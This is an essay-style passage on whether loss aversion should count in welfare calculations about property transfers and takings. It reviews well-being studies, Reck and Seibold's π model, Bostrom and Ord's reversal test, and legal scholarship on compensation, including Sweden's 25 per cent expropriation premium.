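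In Germany, the researchers measured life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They controlled for changes in health, employment and marriage, among other things. A rise of one unit in log income, which multiplies income by about 2.7, went with an increase in life satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations. An equal fall went with a decrease of 0.11, about twice as much. This ratio matches the usual figure from experiments on choice.

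The ratio varied with the size of the loss, however. In the fitted model, any fall in income lowers life satisfaction by a fixed 0.014 standard deviations, plus an amount that grows with the size of the fall. The fixed penalty matters most when the loss is small. The model implies that a fall from $50,000 to $45,000 reduces well-being more than four times as much as a rise from $45,000 to $50,000 increases it.

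In Britain, the researchers measured psychological distress with a questionnaire about symptoms. With the same kinds of controls, a one-unit fall in log income went with a rise in distress of 0.03 standard deviations, while gains had no significant effect. These figures support an asymmetry but don't give a useful λ, because the effect of gains may be zero, and dividing by it could produce almost any number.

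*The Value Function with Life Satisfaction Data* (Kanninen and Mahler, 2017) also used the German survey, looking at the earnings of 41,259 people who had a job in two successive years. It found that losses had about twice the effect of gains, and the asymmetry remained when the study controlled for health, changes in working hours and changes of job. The distress of losing a job can't explain this result, because the sample left out people who had just become unemployed.

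But their estimates of loss aversion ranged from 1 to 4, depending on the analysis. They measured gains and losses against a reference point, the previous year's earnings plus the average increase that year. The higher the reference point, the larger the estimated loss aversion would be. We can't estimate loss aversion from these data without first deciding what each person was comparing their pay with.

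### Recessions and adaptation

In *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017) compared national economic growth with the well-being of more than four million people in three sets of surveys. The table shows the change in well-being, in standard deviations, associated with a 5 per cent fall or rise in income per person, calculated from their results.

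| Survey | Years | 5% contraction | 5% growth | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 150 countries | 2005–2013 | −0.068 | +0.012 | 5.8 |
| 15 European countries | 1973–2013 | −0.289 | +0.046 | 6.3 |
| US states | 2005–2010 | −0.026 | +0.017 | 1.5 |

The gain in the first row was too small to distinguish from zero, so 5.8 is a very rough figure. The asymmetry is weakest in the American data, which measure growth from one quarter to the next. It became clearer when De Neve and colleagues allowed for effects that appear a quarter late. In Europe, it remained when they left out the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

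The worldwide survey also asked about feelings on the previous day. A 5 per cent economic contraction was associated with a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in the share of people who had worried a lot, while growth had no clear effect on worry. The asymmetry therefore appears in people's daily feelings as well as in their overall judgements of their lives.

A national recession does more than reduce incomes. Many people keep their full pay but fear for their jobs, or see their neighbours lose theirs. When De Neve and colleagues controlled for unemployment, inflation and the level of national income, the effect of a contraction fell by about 40 per cent in the worldwide data and 36 per cent in the European data. Some of the remaining effect may reflect uncertainty about the future, which, like the fear that Bentham described among other owners, should not count as part of λ.

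The effects of losses and gains may also last for different lengths of time. As people get used to a change, its effect on their well-being fades, which is called adaptation. Suppose a gain raises well-being by 1 unit in the first year and an equal loss lowers it by 1 unit. If the gain's effect then halves every year while the loss's effect stays the same, over ten years the gain will add about 2 units in total and the loss will remove 10, about five times as much.

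Hovi and Laamanen (2021), in *Adaptation and Loss Aversion in the Relationship Between GDP and Subjective Well-Being*, found something like this in surveys from more than 30 European countries, some going back to 1975. In a model that ignored adaptation, an economic contraction reduced life satisfaction more than seven times as much as equal growth raised it. When they allowed the effects to change over time, the benefit of growth faded until it was indistinguishable from zero, but most or all of the harm from contractions remained. One possible reason, which Hovi and Laamanen trace to the economist Richard Easterlin, is that people's aspirations rise with income but don't fall as readily when it drops.

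Applying this to a transfer between two people is risky. When a whole country grows richer, some of the benefit may disappear because people compare themselves with neighbours who have also grown richer. A single recipient of land or money would move ahead of the neighbours, so the benefit might last longer. Hovi and Laamanen also warn that their estimates may not be causal.

### Can both sets of results be right?

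People may exaggerate how much losses will hurt and still suffer more from losses than they benefit from equal gains. Merkle's second sample fits this description, since the asymmetry fell by half between expectation and experience. The results of Kermer and colleagues are also consistent with it. The disagreement is about how much asymmetry remains, and the researchers studied very different losses.

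A student can explain away a $3 loss in ten minutes, and an investor can hope that a better quarter will follow a bad one, but a household that has lost a tenth of its income may have to change how it lives. *Is Subjective Well-Being Insured Against Income Shocks?* (An, Ahn and Kim, 2025) found in 20 years of South Korean data that permanent changes in income had a substantial effect on life satisfaction, while temporary ones had very little. Losing a farm is usually permanent, so Merkle's quarterly returns may be a poor guide to its effect. However, the Korean finding doesn't establish that losses have a larger effect than gains.

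The income studies have a different weakness, because falls in income often have unpleasant causes. Someone who becomes ill may earn less and be less happy, but the illness could account for most of the unhappiness. In the German data, controlling for changes in health, work and family reduced the gap between the slopes for losses and gains by almost half. Survey questions about health are crude, so better controls might reduce the gap further.

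People often earn more by working longer hours or taking a more stressful job, which would hide some of the benefit of the extra money and make losses look worse by comparison. But some people accept lower pay to retire or work part time, which would make losses look milder than they are. Kanninen and Mahler's controls for health and working hours deal with part of this problem, but they too say that their data can't establish a causal effect. They suggest studying falls in income that happen at random or through events outside people's control.

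The effects are also small. In Germany, dividing a household's income by 2.7 went with a drop of only about 0.2 points on the 11-point scale. Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, likewise found that well-being in Europe fell during both crises on most measures, but not by a large amount and not everywhere. Small effects do not by themselves weaken the argument from loss aversion, which depends on the ratio between the effects of losses and gains. But they make that ratio hard to estimate, because a slight error in the effect of a gain can double or halve the ratio. They also suggest that the ratio can be high because extra income does little for people who already have enough, even if losing some income does them only modest harm.

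For a lasting loss of income, an experienced λ between 1.2 and 2 seems reasonable. The German studies support the upper end, though hidden causes such as illness probably inflate their estimates. Merkle's main sample supports the lower end. The ratios of about 6 from national recessions are much less relevant to a transfer, because they include the effects of unemployment and general fear. The break-even ratio for a transfer would therefore also lie between 1.2 and 2.

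### People whose land the state has taken

A fall in income leaves a person with the same house and neighbours, so it may differ a good deal from losing property. Much of the evidence on compulsory takings comes from China. *Household-level welfare effects of land expropriation* (Randolph, 2023) reports that the state took an average of 1,600 square kilometres of land a year there between 2004 and 2018.

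Wang and Qian (2018), in *Gains and losses*, used a 2013 survey of Chinese households to study farmers who had lost land in this way. The takings raised the farmers' incomes but significantly reduced their happiness. The published version (2019) reaches the same result after matching these households with similar ones that had not lost land, and concludes that the extra income did not make up for the harm. Happiness fell more among households that had lost a large part of their land and where compensation was unequal. Non-monetary compensation made no significant difference.

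We would expect this pattern if losing land does harm that money doesn't repair, but it also has possible explanations that don't involve loss aversion. Households that lost land did more work away from the farm, which could have both raised their income and made them less happy. The effect of unequal compensation suggests that some farmers resented their treatment, and people can resent an unfair deal even if they weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1). Some may also have feared for their future, since farmland can support a family in old age in a way that a single payment may not.

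What people receive in return can also reverse the result. China's *hukou* system registers households as rural or urban, and rural households face more restrictions on their rights. *Hukou Changes and Subjective Well-Being* (2015) studied households that gained urban registration because the state had taken their land. The new status substantially increased their well-being, especially for heads of households. A large enough benefit can evidently offset at least some of the harm of losing land, though this doesn't show that the households were glad to lose it.

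Most other research on takings has measured different outcomes. Randolph compared the work and earnings of households that had lost land with those of other households. *Effect of Land Expropriation on Land-Lost Farmers' Health* (2019) suggests that losing land causes anxiety and insecurity, but it lacked the data to test this. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of research on well-being, lists only two publications on expropriation, both about farmers in China.

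Few studies, if any, compare how much people suffered when the state took their property with how much the recipients benefited. Without that comparison, we can't estimate λ, even if the farmers' happiness fell a lot. Researchers would have to follow both the farmers and the people who later lived or worked on the land, starting before anyone knew which fields the state would take. They would also need to separate the effect of the loss itself from the effects of poor compensation and the strain of finding new work.

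## Should a welfare calculation count loss aversion?

Suppose researchers found that farmers weigh a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain when they choose, but that a loss, once it happens, feels only 1.2 times as bad as an equal gain feels good. A government deciding whether to move a field from one farmer to another could set λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, at 2 or 1.2, or it could ignore loss aversion and set it at 1. More data wouldn't settle which value to use, because that depends on what makes a person's life go better or worse.

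Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent part of this choice by a number π (pi). It is 1 if loss aversion is a true preference that policy should respect, and 0 if it is a bias that policy should look through. In the simple rule for transfers, the break-even ratio then becomes

1 + π(λ − 1)

If λ is 2, the ratio is 2 when π is 1, and 1 when π is 0. Reck and Seibold allow only these two values of π, but someone who thinks the two views are equally likely could set π at one half, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

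### A preference or a mistake?

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose. If someone refuses £200 for a ring that would sell for £50, an economist counts losing it as a harm of more than £200 and doesn't ask whether the attachment is sensible. On this view, loss aversion deserves the same respect as any other preference. Respecting it also guards against abuse, because officials who could overrule preferences they thought mistaken could overrule anyone whose land they wanted. Zamir supports counting loss aversion. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, adds that theories which base all our reasons on our preferences have no plausible way to condemn a preference for the status quo.

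In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) treat loss aversion as a source of bias. They cite an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this description, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Only 22 per cent chose it when the description said instead that 400 people would die, though the programmes were the same. If new wording can reverse what people want, at least one of their preferences is a poor guide to what is good. Oprea's finding that people misjudge gambles supports the same view, as does Kermer and colleagues' finding that people exaggerate how bad a loss will feel.

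The disease experiment is most persuasive as an argument against counting loss aversion when outcomes differ only in how they are described. Credit card companies once lobbied to have the gap between card and cash prices called a cash discount, presumably because customers would resent a surcharge more. A customer who pays $102 by card has the same money left under either label. But an evicted family had a house, and calling the eviction a missed gain doesn't make it one. The experiment shows that reference points can be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that falling below them does no harm.

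### Which policies depend on the answer?

Reck and Seibold don't take a side. They ask which conclusions about policy would change if π were 0 instead of 1. In their model, a person buys an amount x of some good, spends the remaining money y on other things, and has a reference point r for the good. The person's choices maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, r)

Here u(x) is the value of the good itself, and v(x, r) is the extra payoff from comparing it with the reference point. In the simplest version, v is zero when the person has at least r, and falls by a fixed amount for each unit they are short. Their welfare is

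u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

so it matches what they are trying to maximise only if π is 1.

A policy's direct effect on welfare is the change in a person's payoff if they keep making the same choices, and its behavioural effect comes from the change in their choices. If π is 1, small changes in behaviour hardly matter, because the person was already choosing what was best for them. If π is 0, the change in v doesn't count, but changes in behaviour matter, because the wish to avoid losses was leading the person to buy too much of the good.

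Suppose a family rents grazing land at €10 a hectare. An extra hectare is worth €20 to them when they have none, and €1 less for each hectare they already have, so without loss aversion they would rent 10. But they regard 16 hectares as normal, and each hectare short of that feels like a loss of €4. They rent 14, because at that point one more hectare is worth €10 to them, €6 for its grass and €4 for the loss it avoids.

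| Change | Effect on welfare if π = 1 | Effect on welfare if π = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The family's idea of normal falls from 16 hectares to 15 | +€4 | 0 |
| Their idea of normal falls from 12 hectares to 11 | +€1.50 | +€1.50 |
| The state taxes land at €1 a hectare and returns the money as a fixed payment (normal is 16) | −€0.50 | +€3.50 |

In the first row, the family still rents 14 hectares but is now only one hectare short of what they consider normal. In the second, they rent exactly the amount they consider normal, so they drop from 12 hectares to 11 and save €10 by giving up land that was worth €8.50 to them. The tax makes them rent 13 hectares instead of 14. If their loss aversion is a mistake, the tax has made them better off by stopping them from paying €10 for land worth €6.50. If it is a true preference, they also bear an extra loss of €4, and the tax has made them slightly worse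 off.

Reck and Seibold show more generally that π affects the size of the benefit from a lower reference point but can't turn it into a harm. For a change in price, though, π can determine whether the policy does good or harm. Their proof assumes that sensitivity to losses doesn't diminish as losses grow, as the straight-line value function also does.

### Retirement in Germany

Germans born in 1946 had a Normal Retirement Age of 65, which official letters presented as the normal time to stop work. They were about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached it than the pattern at neighbouring ages would predict, even though the reward for each extra year of work rose at 65. Reck and Seibold treat 65 as a reference point for leisure, so that any work after it feels like a loss of free time. Raising the normal age therefore lowers the leisure reference point, because people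 expect less leisure.

They simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raised the normal age to 66. The other increased the bonus for working past 65 from 6 to 10.4 per cent of the pension a year, which makes leisure more expensive. The table shows the change in total welfare per worker, including the effect on the pension system's finances.

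| Reform | If π = 1 | If π = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Retirement Age rises to 66 | +€8,749 | +€7,638 |
| Bonus for later retirement rises to 10.4% | −€523 | +€8,219 |

The bigger bonus pays people to work beyond what they still regard as normal. If π is 1, the extra work counts as a loss of about €8,700 per worker, which cancels the benefit. If π is 0, the workers had been retiring too early and the bonus helps correct this. The best bonus would then be about 20 per cent a year, compared with about 8 per cent if π is 1.

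Raising the normal retirement age increases total welfare on either view, but it can do so at the expense of the workers whose expectations it lowers. In practice, such reforms also cut the pensions of people who retire before the new age. Reck and Seibold calculate that the average worker would then be worse off by about €1,300 if π is 1, or €2,400 if π is 0, while the pension system would gain about €10,000.

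The simple model also implies that the normal age should be as high as possible. This conclusion is weaker if workers have a reference point for spending as well as for leisure, because a higher normal age then makes early retirees feel poorer. Under Reck and Seibold's preferred estimate of this effect, the benefit of raising the age to 66 falls to about €2,700 if π is 1, and the best age is slightly below 66. If π is 0, the benefit hardly changes and the best age is above 68.

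### Protected holdings or modest expectations?

In the simple model, a government can reduce the harm of a loss either by leaving people with more or by leading them to expect less. Laws that protect property leave present owners with more, but they also encourage owners to expect to keep everything, which makes any later taking worse. Fixed-term rights, such as rights to land that always returns to the state after fifty years, avoid this problem. The argument from loss aversion may therefore favour modest expectations over strong protection.

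If we applied Reck and Seibold's result without limit, the state should tell everyone to expect nothing. Reck and Seibold doubt that workers would believe 80 was a normal age to retire, and owners who saw their neighbours keep their farms would probably not believe they should expect to lose theirs. If owners did believe it, they might stop draining their fields or repairing their barns, as Bentham feared. The model also leaves out the distress of hearing the news, which may be most of the loss for someone who already counts on keeping a farm. So the result is a better guide to rights the state has yet to grant than to rights people already rely on.

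The result also depends on whether people who seem to overweight losses are instead underweighting gains, which would lead to the same purchases. If they are, raising reference points would increase welfare. Reck and Seibold consider underweighting unlikely, because psychological and brain-imaging studies suggest that the pain of a loss is real.

### What would each theory of well-being count?

Setting π at 0 or 1 doesn't explain why loss aversion should or shouldn't count. We need a theory of well-being for that, which is an account of what makes a life good for the person living it.

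Hedonists believe that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. They would replace the λ from people's choices with the experienced λ, which is probably between 1.2 and 2 for a lasting loss of income. To estimate it for land, they would need repeated ratings from owners and recipients, starting with the first rumours of a transfer, because dread beforehand counts as much as grief afterwards. Brain scans of people gambling suggest that losses hurt, but can't show how long an evicted family will suffer. Reck and Seibold also cite a 2009 study in which strategies for regulating emotion reduced loss aversion. If such strategies worked for people who had lost a home, a hedonist would give the loss less weight.

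Preference theorists judge a life by whether the person gets what they want. Those who count actual preferences can estimate λ from people's choices, but only from choices about the thing at stake, not from coin tosses. Many others count what people would want if they were well informed and thought clearly, so they would need to know whether people would still be loss averse once their mistakes were corrected. Researchers could tell owners how others felt five years after losing similar land, point out any errors in the owners' reasoning, and ask them again what they would accept for their own. Owners who had expected to be miserable would presumably ask for less after learning that such misery is rare.

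Nebel doubts that information would remove all preference for the status quo, because people show it even when they know just as much about the alternatives. He argues that a theorist who insists that ideal preferences ignore which option is the status quo assumes the bias is irrational without showing why. He also considers the charge that the bias is arbitrary. Suppose a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents or expense. Most people would think it silly to refuse just because Britain drives on the left now. Nebel explains that refusing seems silly because driving on the left has no value for its own sake, but a theorist who derives every reason from preferences can't give that explanation. Such a theorist may therefore have to count whatever loss aversion remains after preferences are corrected.

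According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If the list also includes security or attachment to a place, losing a home can seriously harm even someone with a λ of 1. The relevant evidence would then include how long the family has lived there and whether they have anywhere else to go. The same theory might give no protection to a share portfolio, however much its owner hates losing money. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines two strangers who each lose a $10 bill and end up with the other's. Neither has any reason for regret, because money matters only for what it can buy. Anyone who counts security directly may count it twice if they also multiply the loss by λ, because owners may hate losing a home partly for the security it gives them.

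### The reversal test

Whichever theory we use, we may judge the present distribution of property too favorably because we are used to it. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this status quo bias, originally in debates about making people more intelligent. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is best. A quantity can usually take many values, and few of them are better than the values on either side, so it would be a coincidence if we already had one of those few.

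Bostrom and Ord report a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply and the other with a cheaper, less reliable one. Sixty per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second preferred the service they had, and fewer than 6 per cent of each group wanted the other group's service. Some customers may have adapted their homes to their supply, but it is unlikely that so many in each group just happened to have the service that suited them best.

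To apply the test to holdings, suppose one farmer has 100 hectares and another has 60, and someone objects to moving a hectare from the first to the second. Would it be better to move a hectare from the second to the first? If not, we need to know why 100 and 60 is the best division.

Loss aversion could explain this. With logarithmic utility and a λ of 2, a transfer raises the total only if the loser has more than twice as much as the recipient. Moving a hectare in either direction would therefore lower the total, so the present division passes the test. But a division of 100 and 90 hectares, or 100 and 51, would also pass once the farmers were used to it. If loss aversion doesn't count (π = 0), only an equal division passes.

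Bostrom and Ord accept that people's feelings about a change are among its consequences. They also allow that participants who kept their mugs may have become attached to them, which need not be irrational. They worry that the person judging a policy may be biased, including about how upset other people will be. A defender of present holdings should therefore rely on measurements of harm to owners, not just on a sense that owners would be devastated.

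Transition costs are another possible answer to the test. The United States might be right to keep its traditional units even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Transferring a farm to a new owner also involves surveys, legal fees and perhaps a lost harvest. Bostrom and Ord reply that a transition happens once, while its benefits can last indefinitely.

If the pain of losing property fades, it is also a temporary loss, which a lasting gain can eventually outweigh. Suppose a field is worth 1 unit a year to its owner and 1.1 to the recipient. Taking it causes the owner extra pain of 1 unit in the first year, and this pain halves each year after that. The extra pain adds up to about 2 units, so the transfer's gain of 0.1 a year takes about 20 years to make up for it. If the extra pain never fades, the transfer lowers total welfare every year.

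Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which accounts for transition costs. They imagine that a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and that people offset it with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison disappears. If nobody would then want to undo the treatment, it was probably worth having even without the poison.

This test is less convincing for property. Suppose a flood covers ten hectares of one village's land, and the council replaces them with ten from a neighbouring village. Twenty years later the water recedes. We might well let the first village keep both pieces of land, but that doesn't show that the council should have moved the land if there had been no flood. By now the first village counts the extra land as its own, and the second has had twenty years to get used to doing without it. Bostrom and Ord considered a similar reply about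 intelligence, that people might have become used to the treatment, and thought the effect too small to matter. In the property case, whether people have become used to a division is central to the argument.

### Conserving what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason to favour the status quo. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for how much value it contains. Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later receives ten more, along with twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived, whereas a larger herd seems to make up fully for the one he lost.

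If Cohen is right, losing an existing thing of value is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one. Nebel points out that this would give loss aversion some moral weight and allow some preferences for the status quo to pass the reversal test. But it doesn't provide a number to replace λ. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how far we should honour this reason to preserve existing value when it conflicts with other reasons. Cohen remained a socialist and held that inequalities due to luck are unjust. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, argues that this view of equality conflicts with Cohen's conservatism, so even people who accept both may disagree about whether to leave an unequal distribution alone.

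Cohen's principle also protects things from destruction more clearly than it protects owners from losing them. If the state demolishes a fine old farmhouse to build a better one, something valuable is lost, whereas the building survives if the state gives it to another family. The first family's relationship with the house may not survive, and Cohen's idea of personal value would count that loss. But that idea would give little protection to a landlord who had never visited the house, and none to money.

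Nebel now prefers a version of conservatism that covers only beings for whom things can go well or badly. It would protect the members of the first family as individuals but would give no separate reason to preserve their bank balance.

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that conservatism is status quo bias turned into a theory. Nebel agrees that the two are closely connected, but concludes that the bias is sometimes rational. That defence works only where the thing itself, or someone's relationship with it, is valuable for its own sake. A family home or a village common may qualify, but people hold most of their wealth for what it can buy or earn.

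## Which holdings would the findings protect, and how strongly?

A legislator can't measure every owner's attachment to every possession, so a law based on loss aversion would have to set protection by broad category of property. Existing law already treats gains and losses differently. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a city to pay when it takes a strip of someone's garden for a road, but the Constitution doesn't require homeowners to pay when the city builds a station that doubles the price of their houses. Lawyers call the first a taking and the second a giving.

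### Explaining the law and justifying it

The legal scholars Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky argued in 2001 that the state should charge for givings just as it pays for takings. Otherwise, they said, it will misjudge which projects are worthwhile, and a few people will get rich at public expense. Zamir asks why the law does not do this. One suggestion is that constitutions restrict takings because a political faction might use them to punish its enemies. He finds this unconvincing, since politicians are probably more eager to enrich their friends than to punish their enemies. He thinks loss aversion is the best explanation. The owner of the garden resents losing it, while other taxpayers hardly notice that they got no windfall from the station.

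Zamir finds the same pattern in disputes between private people. Someone who carelessly floods a neighbour's field usually has to pay for the damage, but someone who drains it without being asked can seldom claim a share of the benefit. Courts make an exception for people who rescue a neighbour's life or property in an emergency. He suggests they do this because a rescuer prevents a loss.

The law could have come to match people's psychology because people who have lost something are more likely to sue than people who missed a gain, so courts have developed more rules about losses. It could also match because judges and legislators share the common moral view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them.

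Neither account shows that the law is right. If people wrongly believed that losses do more harm than equal gains do good, they would still sue over losses more often, and judges would still sympathise with them. Zamir can explain the law by showing only that people treat losses as worse, but to justify it he must show that losses are worse. He therefore argues separately that every main theory of welfare should count loss aversion.

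If that argument succeeds, it has consequences for reform. Zamir suggests that a law reducing people's rights might apply only to those who have not yet acquired them. He also warns against adopting a reform on the assumption that legislators can reverse it if it fails, because the people who gained from it will by then regard its benefits as theirs.

Zamir doubts that governments can avoid these problems by changing what people count as a loss. The US government and most states began to publish tax breaks as a form of spending, hoping that legislators would then grant fewer of them, but legislators carried on as before. He thinks landowners would be even less likely to see the seizure of their land as a missed gain. If he is right, governments will find it hard to reduce the harm of takings by lowering present owners' expectations.

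### Stronger protection for land than for money

A constitution entrenches a right when changing it takes more than a simple majority. Procaccia and Segal (2001), in *Super Majoritarianism and the Endowment Effect*, ask which property rights people would entrench if they knew their own tastes but not what they would own. If each person has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, people who dislike risk would want society to share money equally. Most people have less than the average, so a simple majority could vote for equal shares, and people would have no reason to entrench rights to money.

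Procaccia and Segal assume that people are loss averse about land but not about money. In their example, three people hold 4,900, 1,200 and 900 units of land. The value of land to each of them is the square root of the amount, except that gains above their starting amount count for only half, so λ is 2. Losing a unit matters half as much to someone with four times as much land. People who didn't know which holding would be theirs would therefore want to move land from the largest holder to the smallest until the largest had four times as much as the smallest, which takes 260 units. If gains counted in full, they would want equal shares, and the largest holder would have to give up about 2,567 units.

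A simple majority might take far more than 260 units, so Procaccia and Segal conclude that the constitution should require a larger majority to redistribute land. This safeguard is crude because it also hinders moving the 260 units that everyone would have wanted to move. They acknowledge that their model can't determine how large the majority should be.

They argue that American law fits this distinction between land and money. The government must pay for land it takes but can tax money without compensation. When the Supreme Court ruled against a general income tax in 1895, much of the country's wealth had long been in tangible property, which people might have had to sell to pay the tax. By the time a constitutional amendment allowed the tax in 1913, more wealth was in cash and securities. Bankruptcy laws also often let debtors keep their homes.

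The distinction may also explain two Supreme Court decisions that have puzzled lawyers. In 1978, the Court held that New York had not taken property when it restricted development at Penn Central's railway station by making it a landmark. In 1987, it held that California had taken property when it required the owners of a house to let the public cross their land in return for a building permit. New York's restriction reduced the property's value but left the owners in possession, while the Californian owners lost exclusive use of a strip of their land.

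Procaccia and Segal offer loss aversion as one of several explanations. Another is that the landowners and slaveholders who wrote the Constitution wanted to protect their own wealth. Slaves were among the tangible assets in a typical portfolio of the time, so the model would have given slaveholders strong protection. The model is based on what people would want if they didn't know what they would own, and it leaves out the possibility that they might be enslaved.

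### Does the remedy change how people value a right?

In a case that New York's highest court decided in 1970, eight homeowners sued a cement plant over its dust and noise. The trial court awarded them substantial damages but refused an injunction, an order to stop. Even so, the homeowners appealed. Rachlinski and Jourden (1998), in *Remedies and the Psychology of Ownership*, suggest that the homeowners wanted the power to refuse to sell. An injunction would have forced the plant to get their agreement to keep polluting, while damages let it pollute as long as it paid.

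Rachlinski and Jourden tested whether this power affects how people value a right, using 804 business students at the University of Illinois. In one story, a helicopter company was disturbing birds at a pond that belonged to a conservation trust. Some students read that the trust had a right to stop the flights but could sell it and use the money to buy an island where seals bred. Others read that the trust had enough money to buy either the right or the island. Both groups were choosing between the pond and the island, but only the first started with the right to protect the pond. In a second story, a small company that needed a rare plant to make a pesticide faced a similar choice.

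The law protected the right with an injunction, with damages so high that the other company would probably respect it, or with damages so low that the company probably would not. Students rated their choice from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant a stronger preference for keeping or buying the right. The table combines the two stories.

| Protection | Owners | Potential buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
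| Injunction | 3.75 | 3.16 | 0.59 |
| High damages | 3.18 | 3.19 | −0.01 |
| Low damages | 3.16 | 3.07 | 0.09 |

Ownership mattered only when the law protected the right with an injunction. In the story about the plant, 88 per cent of owners kept the right when it had that protection, while 71 per cent of potential buyers bought it. When the right was protected by high damages instead, 65 per cent of owners kept it and 78 per cent of potential buyers bought it.

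If people become less attached to a right that others can take for a price, a rule that allows takings with compensation may reduce the harm they cause. But nobody in the experiment risked losing anything of their own. The injunction also made ownership certain, so we can't tell whether the students valued the power to refuse or just the certainty. They paid little attention to whether damages were high or low, although high damages make a right more valuable.

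The government can already take most homeowners' land if it pays them, yet many still seem strongly attached to their homes. Perhaps they rarely think about this power because the state rarely uses it. Rachlinski and Jourden don't think their result applies to everything that damages protect. Someone who negligently injures another person's arm owes damages, but people presumably still value their arms highly.

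### Should lawyers rely on the endowment effect?

Klass and Zeiler argue in *Against Endowment Theory* that lawyers should stop relying on the endowment effect. They say that the effect disappears when experimenters change their procedures to rule out other explanations, and that many experimental economists no longer believe in it. A search described in Truth on the Market's *What's Wrong With the Endowment Effect?* (2009) found 255 law journal articles that discussed the effect, of which only 16 cited either of two papers by Plott and Zeiler that challenged it.

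Korobkin's *Wrestling with the Endowment Effect* makes the more modest claim that a good deal of evidence shows the effect in at least some situations, though its scope and cause remain unclear. Zamir answers the doubts by pointing to the overall picture from hundreds of studies, but that reply is weak if many of them share the same flaw. Fehr and Kübler's test in German households is a better reply because it found the effect even with Plott and Zeiler's procedures.

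Klass and Zeiler go too far in saying that the endowment effect disappears, but they are right that lawyers have relied on it too readily. The experiments don't support a general rule that owners suffer extra harm whenever they lose something. Laws that protect homes can instead be justified by the attachments and plans that people build around them.

### How much compensation would be enough?

Suppose a home has a market price of 100, and its owner would accept no less than 150. The state wants the land for a railway. The table shows how much of the owner's loss remains after different payments, and how much the land must be worth to the railway before the state gains by acquiring it.

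| Payment | Owner's remaining loss | The state gains if the land is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 0 |
| Market price (100) | 50 | 100 |
| Market price plus 25% (125) | 25 | 125 |
| Owner's full price (150) | 0 | 150 |

If the land is worth 120 to the railway, a state that pays the market price of 100 will take it and gain 20. The owner, who values the house at 150, loses 50, so the taking does net harm of 30. If the state had to pay 150, it would leave the house alone. If the land were worth 200, the state could pay 150 and still gain 50, and the owner would be no worse off. Full compensation therefore answers the objection from loss aversion without giving the owner a veto.

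Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, likewise measures a loss by the owner's willingness to accept and holds that prompt compensation removes it. But compensation usually can't turn a project's net harm into a net benefit, because whoever pays it loses what the owner gains. In the example, a railway that values the land at 120 does net harm of 30 whatever it pays the owner. Compensation prevents that harm only if the cost deters the state from going ahead.

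Spreading a loss among taxpayers probably reduces the total harm, even though taxpayers may be loss averse too. If a million people share a bill of 150,000, each pays 15 cents, and the evidence for loss aversion is weakest for small sums.

Loss aversion may explain only part of the gap between the owner's price of 150 and the market price, so λ may be below 1.5. *The endowment effect and expropriation* (2009), a blog post from the European Association of Law and Economics (EALE), linked the endowment effect to a Swedish proposal to pay owners up to 125 per cent of market value. In a comment on the post, Alexander Dilger objected that such a premium can be justified without an endowment effect, because people who keep their homes generally value them above the market price, or they would sell. If the home in the example were worth 140 to its owner even as a gain, loss aversion would add only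 10.

If the owner's high price reflects the harm they would suffer, the reason for it doesn't affect how much compensation they need. But an owner who dreads moving may settle in quickly elsewhere. If 120 would make up for the actual loss, a payment of 150 would be too generous, and having to pay it might stop a useful railway. Money may also fail to make up for a loss, as the survey of Chinese farmers suggests.

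Sweden adopted the premium through a government bill, *Ersättning vid expropriation* (Regeringen, 2010), which proposed adding 25 per cent to the market value to take more account of owners losing their property involuntarily. The bill also noted that the bodies taking land were increasingly private and run for profit. It removed a limit on compensation for expectations, so if buyers would pay extra for a field because they expect permission to build on it, the owner would receive that higher price plus the 25 per cent.

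Elf and Svahn (2017), in a thesis at Lund University, confirm that the premium became law in 2010. They add that it does not apply in certain cases where the owner shares in the profit from the new use of the land. In theory, such an owner could now receive less than one who gets ordinary compensation.

A flat premium is simple, but it will not fit every owner. At 25 per cent, the owner in the example would still lose 25, while an owner willing to sell for 105 would gain 20. The state can't solve this by asking people for their minimum price, because they would have an incentive to exaggerate. A premium that rose with the number of years someone had lived in a home would fit the evidence on attachment better than one that is the same for a family home and a company's empty plot.

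### Expectations that courts overlook or encourage too much

Compensation protects people who expected things to stay the same, but others make plans because they expect the law to change when circumstances do. Davidson gives the example of an entrepreneur who is opening a small shop, hopes to expand it, and wants to know that the local zoning board will listen. If the board refuses to adapt its rules, the entrepreneur may never invest.

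Davidson calls such expectations opaque because courts rarely see them. An owner whose land loses value after a change in the law can point to a definite loss and may have a claim. Someone who was put off by a law that never changed usually has no claim and may not know they lost anything. Courts are therefore likely to hear more about the harm of changing property law than about the harm of leaving it unchanged.

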